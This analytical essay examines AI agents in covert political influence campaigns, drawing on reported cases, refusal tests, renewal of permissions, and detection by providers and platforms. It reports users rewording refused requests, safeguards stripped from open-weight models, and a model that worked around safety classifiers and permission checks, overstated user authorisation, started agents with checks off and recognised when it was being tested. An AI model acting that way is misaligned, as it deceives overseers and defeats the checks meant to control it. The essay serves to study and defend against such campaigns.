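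Others have also repeated a line from Meta's report in a stronger form. The Jerusalem Post's *State-backed, private groups used AI agents to manipulate online discourse* quotes Meta on systems that produce and distribute content with "minimal human intervention", but omits the words that follow, "per unit of output". A team of ten that publishes a hundred times as much as before puts far less effort into each post, even though it still has ten people.

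The best public evidence of agents controlling real accounts is an admission by IntelEye, a Tel Aviv firm founded by former employees of the spyware company NSO Group. Its co-founder, Maor Sellek, told The New York Times that the firm had bought 10,000 social media accounts and handed control of them to autonomous agents, which it had built on DeepSeek, a Chinese open-weight model. Only about 1,000 of the accounts worked. The agents commented on posts to raise engagement around Israel's coming elections, but Sellek said they were not very successful. The firm had bought the accounts itself, so its agents did not carry out every stage of the campaign, whereas the US officials quoted by the Post suggested that such agents had.

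Sellek denied that IntelEye runs influence campaigns and described the work as defensive research into how people could misuse weakly protected models. The agents published content both for and against Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu, which is consistent with a test but doesn't prove it was one, since LKM also wrote for opposing sides and did so commercially. Of the campaigns described here, this is the only one whose launcher is named and has offered an explanation. Even if the purpose was research, other users still encountered a discussion of a real election with hundreds of false participants.

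Broader data on X gives some reason to doubt that agents had become common. *More Sophistication, Less Slop*, an analysis by the American technology contractor Two Six Technologies, found that Russian and Chinese inauthentic accounts halved their posting between 2024 and 2026. The number of active accounts fluctuated between 5,000 and 11,000 for each country, with no major increase. The company concluded that these actors were probably using AI to improve quality and were not widely adopting agents to create accounts. The analysis covers one platform and leaves out Iran and private firms, so it cannot refute the newspaper's account. Agents that took over existing accounts, as IntelEye's did, might also not increase the number of active accounts.

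Several of the operations that Anthropic found still relied on people. In the Iranian city of Mashhad, a state-aligned group used Claude to write manuals and plans for a content operation that employed dozens of activists. A Russian operative in the Central African Republic used it to help manage the staff of a propaganda operation, having it draft employment contracts that demanded political loyalty, score journalists' articles and recommend whom to dismiss. This suggests that the operative still found human staff useful.

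No published report gives the longest time any of these systems ran without human attention. That figure would come closest to settling whether a campaign like the one in the candidate A example already exists. Neither the number of posts nor the age of an account is a substitute, because a person who checks in every morning can produce thousands of posts, and an old account may have been run by hand.

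### Reach on the Breakout Scale

Anthropic rates the reach of influence operations on the Breakout Scale, which the investigator Ben Nimmo devised for the Brookings Institution in 2020. The scale measures how far material spreads from where it was first posted. In Category One, it stays within one community on one platform. In Category Two, it spreads to either several platforms or several communities, and in Category Three, to both. In Category Four, mainstream media outside social platforms carry it, and in Category Five, celebrities or other prominent people amplify it. Category Six covers operations that lead to a policy response or other concrete action, or that include a call for violence.

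Meta's case studies give follower counts instead of these categories. For most of the campaigns, the public record is clearer about reach than about how long they ran.

| Campaign | Launcher, as publicly identified | Evidence of how long it ran | Reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bangladesh pipeline | One unnamed person | About 100 batches; videos queued at least a month ahead | Category Three |
| UAE-linked persona | One unnamed person, linked to UAE officials | Hundreds of sessions; posts in June 2026 | Category Three |
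| MEK-linked agent | Staff of MEK-affiliated media | No dates given | Category Two |
| Kenyan batches | Unknown | Several sessions | Category One |
| French news sites | LKM Company; clients unknown | Mid-2025 to at least September 2025 | Category Two |
| Malaysian platform | BBS Bilisim Teknolojileri; clients unknown | News site registered in May 2026 | Category Two |
| Israeli commenting network | Unnamed individuals in Israel; clients unknown | Targeted New York's mayoral race and France's 2026 municipal elections | About 248,000 accounts followed its Instagram accounts, and 32,500 its pages |
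| Iranian network aimed at the US | Unnamed actors in Iran | First half of 2026 | About 79,400 Instagram followers |
| IntelEye's agents | IntelEye | No dates given | About 1,000 working accounts; little success by its own account |

Small differences between categories deserve little weight. Anthropic placed the Bangladesh operation in Category Three because matching videos appeared on several channels and platforms, though it found no evidence that they reached anyone beyond those accounts. It placed the Malaysian platform, whose material also appeared on several platforms, in Category Two because none of that material had spread into authentic communities. By that reasoning, the Bangladesh operation also looks like Category Two.

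The Israeli network's follower counts may include some of its own accounts, because it maintained automated accounts to inflate its main ones. Meta told Axios that the Iranian network's reach was "moderate" and its engagement "meaningful but limited". None of the prominent people and news outlets that its operators approached agreed to collaborate.

The operations with the widest reach depended heavily on people and institutions. The Russian operative in the Central African Republic had Claude prepare material that the FM station Radio Lengo Songo broadcast every day. Anthropic rated the result Category Four. Content from Russian state media workers who used Claude also reached established outlets, although one matching Telegram post had only about 2,000 views.

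A month later, OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* described a Russian and an Iranian campaign. The company rated them 4 and 5 out of 6, the first campaigns it had classed as high-impact, according to Johnson (2026) in *OpenAI says Iran, Russia used AI journalists, think tanks*. Neither campaign resembled an agent running by itself. Mina (2026) reports in *Iran's Borrowed Faces* that the Iranian operators used ChatGPT to revise articles in English and placed almost 100 of them in online publications under seven invented authors. One of these authors, "Ervin B. Hoskins", appeared in a small Florida newspaper.

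The Russian operators worked mainly in Latin America. *OpenAI Disrupts Another Russian Influence Operation With Possible Links to Prigozhin’s Network* (Lautman, 2026) describes how they impersonated government officials, tricked schools into holding events that could serve as anti-Ukrainian propaganda, and ran a fake research organisation. They used ChatGPT to translate and edit their material and to help write reports for their superiors.

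These campaigns reached more people because an editor, a school or a radio station passed the material on. Each was another party in the chain and could have asked who wrote it. An agent posting from its own accounts avoids that question, but it doesn't get the audience that a newspaper or radio station already has.

### Effects on opinion

Even a Category Four rating shows only that many people could have encountered the material. DiResta, who studies influence operations at Georgetown University, accepts that generative AI can increase the quantity and quality of foreign campaigns, but she doubts their effect on public opinion. The cases from 2026 give little reason to dismiss that doubt. Anthropic found that most of the content it uncovered drew little or no authentic engagement. Neither Anthropic nor Meta measured opinions before and after a campaign, or compared people who had seen the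 posts with similar people who had not.

In the UAE-linked case, it is unclear whether the ghost-written testimony was even delivered. Anthropic's summary of trends mentions testimony delivered in a live session of the Human Rights Council, but in its account of the case, Anthropic says it cannot confirm whether any testimony reached its intended audience. Even if delegates heard the testimony, nobody has shown that they acted on it.

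*Don't Panic Yet*, a paper from the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University, argues that commentators overstated the influence of generative AI on the 2024 elections. It gives several reasons to expect small effects: mass persuasion is difficult, campaigns struggle to reach the people they want, targeting messages with AI has had limited success, and social and economic circumstances shape votes more than AI-generated content does. The paper concerns elections held before current agents existed, but its main reasons are about voters and how they use media, and a more capable agent would face the same voters.

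There is better evidence that AI can persuade people in conversation. *The Persuasion Machine* (Rozenshtein, DiResta and Rand, 2026), a recorded discussion, covers research in which chatbots durably reduced belief in conspiracy theories and shifted voters' preferences between candidates. People in such studies have agreed to a conversation and give it their attention, unlike someone who scrolls past a meme from an Iranian account, so the results do not transfer easily to most of the campaigns found so far.

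They apply better to the MEK-linked operation, in which the agent talked directly with people who believed they knew the activist. Its operators also built psychological profiles of dozens of individuals in Iran from about 52,000 archived messages. Holding such conversations with thousands of people at once used to be too expensive for anyone, but agents remove much of that cost. If campaigns move from posting to talking, findings that posts have weak effects will be a less reliable guide to their influence.

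Some of the harm in these cases does not depend on persuasion. The MEK-linked operators sorted people inside Iran by arrest history, among other things, and had that information whether or not anyone came to support the group. The activist lost control over what was said in his name, and his contacts discussed politics with an agent posing as him, in a country where such conversations can be dangerous.

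## When the model can refuse, and when the launcher must be asked again

The campaigns that Anthropic uncovered ran on a model that can refuse work, and it refused some in at least two of them. A provider's model has many chances to refuse, because the agent calls it for the first instruction and for every later step. If the agent's permission has an end date, the launcher must also decide whether to renew it.

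### The first instruction

The instruction "Build support for candidate A until the vote" gives a model little reason to refuse. The model otherwise has only the launcher's stored files and a list of available tools, which usually do not show who the launcher is, who is paying, or whether readers will know whose posts they are seeing. A model that refused such instructions would mostly turn away ordinary volunteers and campaign staff.

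*An update on our election safeguards* (Anthropic, 2026) describes a test with 600 election-related prompts. Half are harmful, and half are legitimate, such as requests for campaign content. A model that declines the legitimate requests does badly on the test, because Anthropic counts those refusals as mistakes.

The model could ask a question before it starts, such as whether the posts will appear under the campaign's own name, but it cannot check the answer. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 reports that Mythos 5.1 accepts unverifiable claims of authorisation somewhat more readily than the earlier Claude Opus 5. The finding comes from a general audit of the model's behaviour, but a launcher who writes "the campaign office has approved this" is making such a claim. Asking still helps, because a launcher with covert plans then has to lie, and the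 provider may have a record of the lie.

A model might not refuse even when the campaign's purpose is explicit. In the UAE-linked operation, Claude received the mission of dismantling the Muslim Brotherhood from a stored file in hundreds of sessions, and the work went ahead. A lawful pressure group might describe its aims in similar words.

### Later steps

As the agent works, the model receives evidence that was not in the first instruction. When the agent in the candidate A example writes a biography for a neighbour who does not exist, the deception is part of the task. The model can decline that step and continue with the rest. Mythos 5.1 did something similar in a test where it was asked for a scene in a novel involving a deceptive phone call about polling locations. It engaged with the scene but left out the script for the call, which would have worked just as well outside the novel.

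Most steps contain no such evidence. An agent running a covert campaign spends much of its time summarising what people say about a tax, writing ten versions of a post, translating them and reporting which did best. A party's press office and a shoe shop both need this work done, which is why the Kenyan operator could use one template for politics and retail. If the software sends the model only a draft to shorten, the model has no information about who controls the accounts or what readers have been told about them.

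People can also divide the work so that none of them sees the whole campaign. Anthropic found shared instruction files that let people produce content without coordinating or even knowing who the others were. Someone who reviewed many sessions might notice the pattern, but a model answering one request has no access to the other sessions, so it cannot refuse on the basis of them.

A model can also make the mistake of judging small falsehoods one at a time. Mythos 5.1 is more likely than other recent Claude models to follow a system prompt (the background instructions that software gives a model) that asks it to assert something false if it judges the falsehood fairly harmless. Inventing one neighbour who likes candidate A's bus plan may well be fairly harmless, but the agent can create a dozen such neighbours in separate requests, and together they give readers a false impression of local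 opinion.

A model can also warn without refusing. In one of the Russian state-media operations, Claude marked some claims as unverified, and the user told it to drop the caveats and present everything as confirmed. Only the user saw the warning, not the readers who needed it.

### Refusal in tests

*How OpenAI, Google, and Anthropic Plan to Handle the 2026 US Midterms* (Bernard, 2026) reports that US senator Mark Warner wrote to technology companies in March 2026 to recommend measures against deceptive election material. Anthropic has published detailed figures on how often its models refuse to help with such material. The refusal rates depend heavily on what the model is given in each test.

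Models handle single requests almost perfectly. In the 600-prompt test in April 2026, Claude Opus 4.7 responded appropriately every time and Claude Sonnet 4.6 did so 99.8 percent of the time. In September, Mythos 5.1 gave harmless responses to 99.67 percent of the harmful prompts and refused none of the legitimate ones.

The same models do worse in longer conversations. For the April report, Anthropic simulated users who worked towards an influence operation step by step. Sonnet 4.6 responded appropriately 90 percent of the time and Opus 4.7 94 percent. On a newer set of election conversations, which Anthropic introduced with Opus 5, Mythos 5.1 scored 90 percent. In one conversation, the user repeatedly reworded a request for a list of supporters with made-up identities. The model kept declining, but while doing so it described how to construct such a list.

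If each conversation had an independent 10 percent chance of going wrong, seven conversations would give a launcher slightly better than even odds of at least one inappropriate response. The true odds could be higher or lower, since failures probably cluster around particular requests and some would be little use to a campaign. But a launcher can try many times, and an agent can repeat the attempts without fatigue.

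Anthropic also tests whether a model will run an entire campaign. It gives the model simulated social platforms, with tools for creating or acquiring accounts, posting and tracking results, and tells it to run a campaign lasting several weeks. The simulation imposes account bans and rate limits, as real platforms do. In one scenario, the model is told to use fake grassroots activity to depress turnout and enthusiasm for a candidate. In the other, it is told to find and inflame divisions between demographic groups.

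The fully trained models refused both the voter suppression and the polarisation scenarios. To measure what the models could do if they didn't refuse, Anthropic tests a "helpful-only" variant with reduced safety training. This variant attempts each scenario eight times at each of three levels of difficulty, and Anthropic reports the median score, out of 32, at the hardest level. On voter suppression, the helpful-only Mythos 5.1 scored 29.5 and the helpful-only Opus 5 scored 23.5. On polarisation, they scored 28.5 and 26.0.

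| Test, September 2026 | Version of the model | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 300 harmful election prompts | Mythos 5.1, no system prompt | 99.67% harmless responses |
| Election conversations | Mythos 5.1, no system prompt | 90% appropriate (± 5 points) |
| Election conversations | Fable 5.1, with the system prompt of Anthropic's public chat service | 88% appropriate (± 6 points) |
| 112 harmful tasks on a computer | Mythos 5.1, without production safeguards | 85.71% refused |
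| Simulated influence campaigns | Mythos 5.1, fully trained | Refused |
| Simulated influence campaigns | Mythos 5.1, helpful-only | 29.5 and 28.5 out of 32 |

In April, only two of the models that Anthropic tested without safeguards completed more than half of the campaign tasks, and the company expected them to need substantial human direction. By September, Mythos 5.1 scored so close to the maximum that Anthropic considered the test saturated. The company still would not conclude that the model can run deceptive operations with less than 10 percent human oversight. That threshold, part of its risk framework, also covers winning people's trust and changing their beliefs over time. One reason for Anthropic's caution was that the simulated users were copies of Claude.

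A newer model is not necessarily more likely to refuse. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, published three weeks after the one for Mythos 5.1, found that Opus 5.5 handled conversations about influence operations less well than Opus 5 had. Opus 5.5 also refused malicious requests at the lowest rate of the models compared when acting as an agent on coding and computer tasks, although Anthropic ran those tests without the extra safeguards it applies in production.

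The campaign test has a more basic limitation for cases like candidate A's. Both of its scenarios clearly violate Anthropic's rules, so the model has grounds to refuse at the first instruction, which it would not have with the volunteer's sentence. A more relevant test would start with a lawful instruction, provide a tool for opening accounts, and count how often the agent invents supporters without being told to.

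Models may also refuse more often in tests than in real use, if they can tell the difference. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) examines Anthropic's general behavioural audit of the later Claude Mythos 5.2. In 43 percent of the audit's transcripts, evidence from inside the model indicated that treating the situation as a test had affected one of its choices, compared with 35 percent for Mythos 5.1. These percentages do not come from the influence-campaign test, and cheema objects that Anthropic gives little indication of how much the awareness changes behaviour, or in which direction. Until it does, the refusal rates could be too high by an unknown amount.

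### Refusal in real operations

The Russian operative in the Central African Republic asked Claude to name real people as militants, so that the security forces would act against them. Claude refused. It also objected to the political weighting in a system for scoring the radio station's staff. In both cases the user reworded the request and carried on.

On the Malaysian platform, Claude also refused some requests completely and others in part. It identified one document as material for political defamation and objected to language that openly evoked a psychological operation. The user again negotiated different wording to keep building the same thing. In a separate Chinese operation to recruit informants among people in contact with Uyghur fighters in Syria, Claude declined to create fake personas on a large scale.

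These refusals had some effect. The request to name militants was perhaps the most dangerous one in the Central African case, and the user had to settle for something else. But the operation continued and became one of those with the widest reach. Anthropic first identified it after a tip from All Eyes on Wagner, a project that investigates the Russian mercenary group, so the refusals apparently had not brought the account to the company's attention.

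Published cases probably make refusal look less effective than it is, because people who give up after a refusal leave no campaign to investigate, and nobody knows how many there are. The cases do show that refusing a single request is a poor way to stop someone determined. When a user who has just tried to get a named person arrested rewords the request, the model should be more suspicious of the new version. The model may not have that history in a new session. Agent software could record refusals in the same files that preserve the mission between sessions, although a launcher who controls those files could delete the records.

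### Permission that runs out

A time-limited mandate is permission to act that lapses unless the launcher renews it. If an agent runs every 30 minutes, daily renewal caps its unattended runs at 48 and weekly renewal at 336. Without a time limit, the volunteer's agent would run 1,008 times before the vote.

At the maximum rate of ten posts per run, the volunteer would have 480 new posts to review at each daily renewal, or 3,360 at each weekly one. Reading a sample can be nearly as useful as reading them all. If 24 of the 480 posts attacked candidate B, a random sample of 48, which takes 12 minutes to read, would have a more than 90% chance of including at least one of those attacks. The software should choose the sample, because an agent that picked its own examples could leave out the worst ones.

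As well as the agent's posts, a useful renewal notice would list the accounts it controls, the people it has criticised, any changes to its stored instructions, and any step the model refused. The volunteer could then renew the permission, narrow it or let it lapse. If the volunteer does not reply, the agent should stop. Otherwise, a launcher who has lost interest will ignore the notice and the campaign will continue.

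Renewal mainly guards against inattention, like that of the volunteer who stopped checking in the third week. Someone who wants a covert campaign will renew it. But renewal also makes excuses harder, since a person who saw a list of a dozen invented neighbours and pressed "continue" cannot plausibly blame the agent for them.

A renewal loses its purpose if software carries it out automatically. In a Russian espionage operation that Anthropic disrupted, scheduled jobs renewed stolen access tokens with no one involved. A launcher could script the renewal of an agent's permission just as easily.

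The agent may also get around the check. While monitoring its own staff's use of Mythos 5.1, Anthropic found rare cases in which the model worked around safety classifiers or broken permission checks, sometimes by overstating what the user had authorised. In very rare cases, it started other agents with permission checks turned off. All of this occurred in fewer than 0.01 percent of monitored responses, and the model was trying to finish the user's task. Still, an agent that runs a thousand times without supervision has many opportunities to do the same. The expiry date should therefore be kept where the agent cannot change it, such as in an access key that stops working on a set day.

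### Approval by habit

The usual objection to check-ins is that people stop reading what they approve. A volunteer who has renewed an agent's permission every day for ten days without finding a problem is likely to renew it on the eleventh out of habit. Chan and colleagues cite research showing that people already rely too much on some automated systems, and add that a fault may not be obvious to a user without the relevant expertise.

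Anthropic's cases provide some recent evidence of how people supervise agents, though the people are criminals and spies. In the hacking operations it studied, agents did more and more of the work, while people kept control of choosing targets, making money from the results and reviewing the agents' findings. In the Russian espionage operation, the human operator stepped in mainly to revise the files that drove the automated work. These people focused on the decisions that mattered to them and left the rest to the agents. Anthropic did not measure how carefully they read what they reviewed, so the cases cannot show how often people approve work out of habit.

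One reply to the objection is that the software could let routine posts through and wait for approval only when the agent wants to open a new account, criticise a new target or change its goal. In the candidate A example, a dozen new accounts and the first attack on candidate B would require thirteen approvals, compared with 10,080 if the volunteer approved every post. The volunteer would also see the first invented neighbour before any voter did. The software has to hold the action until the volunteer answers because, as Chan and colleagues point out, an agent can take several consequential actions in quick succession before anyone notices.

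This approach depends on someone defining what counts as new. If only a new named target requires approval, an agent could move from candidate B's tax plan to B's family without asking. The software also would not ask if the agent's tone hardened gradually, as happened with the political personas in Olejnik's tests, which became more extreme when they argued. Reviewing a sample of posts periodically could catch both changes, so a weekly renewal is worth keeping even when the agent must ask about particular actions.

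Approval is no protection when the approver wants the deception. The MEK-linked operation impersonated an activist despite its approval committee.

### Stopping partway through

A refusal at the start prevents all the harm, including harm that nobody would have detected. But the model has the least evidence at that point, so a provider that relied heavily on early refusals would block many lawful campaigns. By the second week the evidence is much better, but in the maximum case the agent has already published 3,360 posts.

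Stopping the agent may not stop everything it started. In the Bangladeshi case, videos were already waiting in YouTube's queue when Anthropic banned the accounts. Chan and colleagues warn that an agent may have created other agents to do parts of its work, and that these may need to be stopped too. When they wrote in 2024, no established method existed for finding out whether an agent had created others.

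The model provider can do little about posts that are already public. Anthropic says its view of an operation ends once the operation goes live, and it has to rely on outside research and shared data to learn what happened next. Taking posts down is up to the launcher, who has the passwords, or the platform. A sudden ban can make removal harder for the launcher, because the agent that loses access to its model may have the only complete list of the accounts and posts. Launchers should keep that list outside the agent.

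Deleting everything would destroy evidence and leave people who had read the posts no better informed. It makes more sense to cancel anything scheduled, save a copy of the posts with their dates and accounts, and then handle each post according to what was wrong with it. Posts by invented people should be removed. A false statement from the volunteer's own account needs a correction that the same readers are likely to see. An accurate post about candidate A's programme, under the volunteer's real name, can stay. The launcher or the platform should tell anyone who had a private conversation with a false persona that the person was not real.

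When a model refuses a step halfway through a campaign, the agent may stop posting or try another tactic on its next run. With OpenClaw's default settings, the launcher would receive no message about the refusal, and the existing posts would stay up.

### Open-weight models

A launcher can avoid refusals, both of the first instruction and of every later step, by running an open-weight model with its safeguards removed. The launcher can also delete any expiry date, since the software runs on their own machine.

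The helpful-only scores suggest that refusal depends heavily on safety training, since the same underlying model refuses a campaign in its safety-trained version and runs it almost perfectly in its helpful-only version. Anthropic does not release the helpful-only variant, but anyone who downloads a model's weights can try to train the refusals out of it. They may not need to, since the small models in Olejnik's persona tests never refused.

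Even so, many operators of covert campaigns have gone to some trouble to use a model that can refuse them. The Iranian groups that Anthropic found used VPNs, which disguise a user's location, and foreign phone numbers to reach a service not offered in Iran. The Bangladeshi operator kept switching accounts. They presumably found Claude more useful or convenient than any model they could run themselves. As open-weight models improve, fewer operators will have that reason to put up with refusals.

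## Who can monitor the agent, and what each of them sees

When a model does not refuse the instruction, someone has to notice the campaign. The model provider, the agent host, the social platform and outside investigators such as journalists all have a chance to. They hold different records, and nobody can follow a campaign from the instruction to its readers.

| Observer | Records it holds | When it can first notice | What it cannot see |
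|---|---|---|---|
| Model provider | Instructions, files and drafts that the software sends to the model; account and payment details | At the first instruction | Text from people or other models; who read the posts |
| Agent host | Running times, network connections, billing details | At the first run | Usually, the purpose of the customer's software |
| Social platform | Registrations, login addresses, devices, posting times, links between accounts, advertising payments | When the accounts open | The instruction; activity on other platforms |
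| Outside investigators | Public posts, website registrations, leaks, interviews | Usually after publication | Prompts, login records, most payments |

### The model provider

People often use a model to plan a campaign, choose its targets and draft its material before they publish anything. A social media site usually sees the operation once its content is circulating, whereas Anthropic "may see it on Claude while the operation is still being built". Some requests can suggest a campaign by themselves. OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) describes users who asked ChatGPT for code to automate logins and manage interactions across several social platforms.

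Operators also reveal who they are. The Iranian groups that Anthropic found disguised their location but repeatedly named their institutions, roles and whereabouts in conversation with Claude. Some of their documents had official footers.

A provider can learn more from an operation's internal paperwork than from its propaganda. In October 2026, OpenAI banned accounts behind the Russian operation in Latin America that it called "Dark Clark". Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026) reports that the operators mainly used ChatGPT to write reports to an unknown superior, and that in most cases OpenAI did not see them create campaign content with it. Antoniuk's *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (2026) reports that much of what their front organisation published was apparently original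 research by local employees who did not know they were working for Russians. A test for machine-written text would have flagged little of that research.

A person who launches an agent alone has no superior to report to, so the provider may never receive evidence of this kind. The provider would instead receive the standing instruction on every run.

If someone drafts posts with Claude and publishes them elsewhere, Anthropic cannot see what happens after publication. But the agent in the candidate A example keeps sending replies and engagement figures back to the model, so the model's provider would still receive some information about the live campaign. Anthropic received similar information about the Malaysian platform, whose operators used Claude to build dashboards that tracked likes and views. One dashboard recorded figures in the millions for a senior official's account, but Anthropic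 could not verify them because they came from the operators' own tools.

### The agent host

A cloud company that hosts an agent knows who pays for the machine, when it runs and which services it contacts. The company may be able to read the standing instruction on the disk, but most customers would object if it did. From the outside, a program that runs every half hour and calls a language model looks much the same whether it is sorting invoices or attacking candidate B.

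This may explain why the published cases rarely mention warnings from hosts. Anthropic credits seven of its nine influence cases to its own detection and investigations, and the other two to outside tips, neither of which came from a host.

Hosting records were useful once an investigation had begun. The French agency's 70 or so news sites looked independent, but they shared one deployment on a hosting service, which let investigators link them to one account. The companies behind the Bangladeshi operator's cloud folders and scheduling service may also have held evidence about the campaign without having any reason to look for it.

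Olejnik (2025), in *AI Propaganda Factories*, an essay for King's College London, argues that investigators should trace a campaign's servers, scheduling software and network proxies to find out who is behind it. An operator can replace a model in an afternoon but tends to keep this infrastructure, which can link activity over time and across accounts even after the writing style has changed.

### The social platform

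A platform can see that a dozen accounts posing as neighbours log in from the same address, even if it can't tell whether a person or an AI wrote their posts. Meta concludes that "behavioral detection approaches remain effective against AI-enabled influence operations". It attributes its removals in the first half of 2026 to behavioural signals, technical indicators and analysis of the links between accounts. In a network run from Ukraine and Bulgaria, for example, one cluster of accounts posted identical messages in very quick succession, which suggested that they were using a script.

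Careful operators can hide many of these signals. An Iranian network aimed at Azerbaijan assigned separate staff and devices to each of its invented news brands, connected through proxies, and kept accounts in reserve. Meta still found the network, but by then about 77,200 accounts were following it on Instagram.

Meta based its conclusion on the networks it caught. Networks whose behaviour didn't give them away would not appear in the report, so readers can't tell from it what share of campaigns the method finds. Meta also expects the growth of agents to test its defences, and says its current advantage is real but probably won't last indefinitely.

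Platforms can sometimes act before a campaign has published anything. Meta took action against about 575,000 mostly dormant accounts in Pakistan, probably mass-produced for later use. Meta also says its systems typically block ads from Doppelganger, a persistent Russian campaign, before anyone sees them. In other cases Meta acts much later. A network originating in France and Spain had Pages with about 184,200 followers by the time Meta removed it.

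If the volunteer's agent used one account under the volunteer's own name, a platform would have few signals to detect it by. The dozen invented neighbours would produce many more, because the agent has to open the accounts, connect to them and make them support one another. Behavioural detection therefore works best against the more deceptive version of the campaign. It would probably miss a single account that gradually turned to personal attacks on candidate B.

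### Outside investigators

Journalists, researchers and campaign groups can compare platforms, obtain leaked documents and interview the people involved. They can also learn something about how a campaign works from its published text. *Propaganda Forensics* (2026) describes an attempt to reconstruct an AI-driven campaign's production process from repeated wording, signs of which model wrote the articles, and instructions that leaked into them. Operators who notice leaked instructions can remove them, but an unattended agent might miss them.

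Outsiders can also use public data to test popular explanations. According to viral claims, strikes on data centres belonging to Yandex, a Russian technology company, had silenced Russian bots. Graphika's *Yandex Strikes, Russian Bots and Influence Operations* examined claims involving Germany's AfD, the American MAGA movement and Reform UK, and found no notable decline in activity. The bots may have run on other machines, or some of the accounts may not have been bots. Settling this would require login and hosting records, which outsiders rarely have.

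Outside investigators often work too slowly to limit a campaign's initial spread. False narratives peak after about a day and a half, while fact-checkers take a median of about four and a half days to publish a correction. *Predicting narrative virality on social media streams for pre-peak misinformation triage* (Altoe, Pinto and Pinto, 2026) describes a system that groups posts making the same claim and looks for unusual activity. It provides about 23 hours' warning, of which about 17 are usable. This warning would help an editor decide what to check first, but finding whoever launched the campaign usually takes much longer than 17 hours.

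### How investigators joined partial views

The Kenyan case began when OpenAI told Anthropic about repeat offenders on OpenAI's service. Anthropic then looked into suspected coordination in Kenya and found the account that was producing batches of 50 tweets. Neither company could have seen the other's prompts without such an exchange, and a launcher who switches providers may otherwise look like a new customer.

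In the Central African case, the tip came from All Eyes on Wagner, whose reporting independently confirmed the identities of people in the network. Prompts often lack such confirmation. With it, Anthropic could use its records to see what those people had asked the model to do.

The investigation of the International Burke Institute, a supposed think tank in Israel, combined records from a model provider and a platform. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) describes users who wrote prompts in Russian, asked for comments in English and told ChatGPT to remove clues to their native language. The comments promoted the institute's website, but OpenAI's models had not produced the articles published there. In a sample of 36 articles, OpenAI found that 34 were copies of work published elsewhere.

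Information from OpenAI led Meta to 7 Facebook accounts, 9 Pages and 8 Instagram accounts. Meta could see things that OpenAI could not, including videos of analysts who did not exist and about $6,400 of advertising, which the operators paid for mostly in US dollars, euros and Guatemalan quetzales. The Pages and the Instagram accounts had only about 200 followers each, too few to attract an investigator's attention on their own.

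Even with both sets of records, nobody established exactly who ran the institute. Meta found links to actors in Russia. OpenAI found signs that a few real people in Israel may have represented the institute at conferences and in article submissions, but could not determine their relationship to the Russian users. The website was registered in February 2025, about 18 months before the two companies published their findings.

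The timing of articles gave investigators a lead in the French case. On 11 September 2025, several of the agency's sites published almost identical articles on the conflict between Congo and Rwanda within three minutes. Anthropic noticed the pattern that day, but its report covers activity that it disrupted from December onwards, so the accounts may have kept working for at least eleven weeks. Waiting for proof after the first sign of coordination reduces the risk of banning an innocent publisher, but it lets the campaign continue in the meantime.

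Two campaigns can also look alike without being connected. OpenAI found an X account posting images of the Philippine president that an earlier Chinese operation had also used, but it didn't consider this enough to prove that the two operations were connected. Accounts often copy one another's images, and agents that search the web for material will probably do so even more often.

### Detecting a campaign instead of a post

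A reader who saw only one of the French agency's articles about Congo would have had little reason to suspect it. The evidence was in the articles' timing and similarity, so a test that examined them one at a time would have missed it. Assenmacher, Adam and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Real-Time and Unsupervised Campaign Detection in Social Media*, describe detecting campaigns as far more meaningful than analysing single accounts, but also more demanding. Software has to compare a continuous stream of posts without knowing in advance what the next campaign will look like.

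Repetition tends to expose campaigns run by people. *Coordination patterns reveal online political astroturfing across the world* found remarkably similar patterns in fake grassroots campaigns on several continents. It attributes this partly to motivation, since participants who do not care about the cause put little effort into making each account distinctive. That explanation may not apply to AI agents, which can give every persona its own voice with almost no effort. But a campaign still has to coordinate its message. In the Southern California simulation, the campaign agents' posts were much more alike than those of ordinary agents, even when the campaign agents had no list of their teammates.

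Looking at many posts together can also make a mediocre detector useful. Suppose software recognises 80 percent of machine-written posts and wrongly flags 10 percent of human ones. It is too unreliable to judge a single post, but over 50 posts it would flag about 40 from an agent and about 5 from a person. This assumes the errors are random. If the software mistakes one person's formal style for a machine's, it may do so in most of that person's posts.

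*Tracing artificial campaigns in social media streams* (Grimme, 2026), published in PLOS ONE, tests this approach. Grimme, a researcher at the University of Münster, used GPT models to generate messages and planted them in real streams of social media posts. Because Grimme knew which posts were artificial, he or she could check how well several detectors identified them. The best detector was based on RoBERTa, a language model suited to classifying text. Combining its results by time, user and topic revealed clear patterns from the artificial "micro-campaigns".

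Grimme applied the method to data from the 2024 US presidential election and found signs of increasing AI-generated content and coordinated activity across users, periods and emerging topics. This result is harder to interpret because nobody has a list of which election posts were AI-generated. Some of the increase could come from ordinary people who used a chatbot to improve their posts, and some from the detector's mistakes. The planted messages all came from one family of models, so the detector might do worse on text from others.

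The method gives stronger evidence that posts belong together than that anyone is deceiving readers. An earlier paper, *Early Detection of Promoted Campaigns on Social Media* (2017), found that post content and account features could reveal a campaign early, but left it to later research to separate legitimate advertising from other kinds of campaign. Agents present the same difficulty. Candidate A's official campaign may also use AI to publish many similar messages in one afternoon under its own name. To distinguish it from a covert campaign, an investigator has to find out who controls the accounts, which requires records other than the posts.

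### Rare campaigns and false alarms

If covert campaigns are rare, even an excellent test will mostly flag agents that aren't running one. Suppose 100 of 1,000,000 agents run covert campaigns, and a test catches 99 percent of those and wrongly flags 1 percent of the rest. It will flag 99 agents that run covert campaigns and 9,999 of the 999,900 that don't, so fewer than one in a hundred flagged agents will be running one.

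The general formula is

share of flagged agents that are covert = *sp* / (*sp* + *f*(1 − *p*)),

where *p* is the proportion of all agents that are covert, *s* is the proportion of covert agents that the test catches, and *f* is the proportion of innocent agents that it flags. Here *p* is 0.0001, *s* is 0.99 and *f* is 0.01, and the result is 0.0098.

Reviewing all 10,098 flagged agents for two hours each would take about 20,200 hours, or roughly ten years of one person's working time. If the company banned them all automatically, it would save that time but punish about 100 innocent owners for every covert campaign it stopped.

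A second test of the same quality would cut the number of flagged agents from 10,098 to about 198, if its errors were independent of the first test's. It would flag about 98 of the 99 covert agents and about 100, or 1 percent, of the 9,999 innocent ones. About half of the remaining agents would be covert, and reviewing them all would take about ten weeks.

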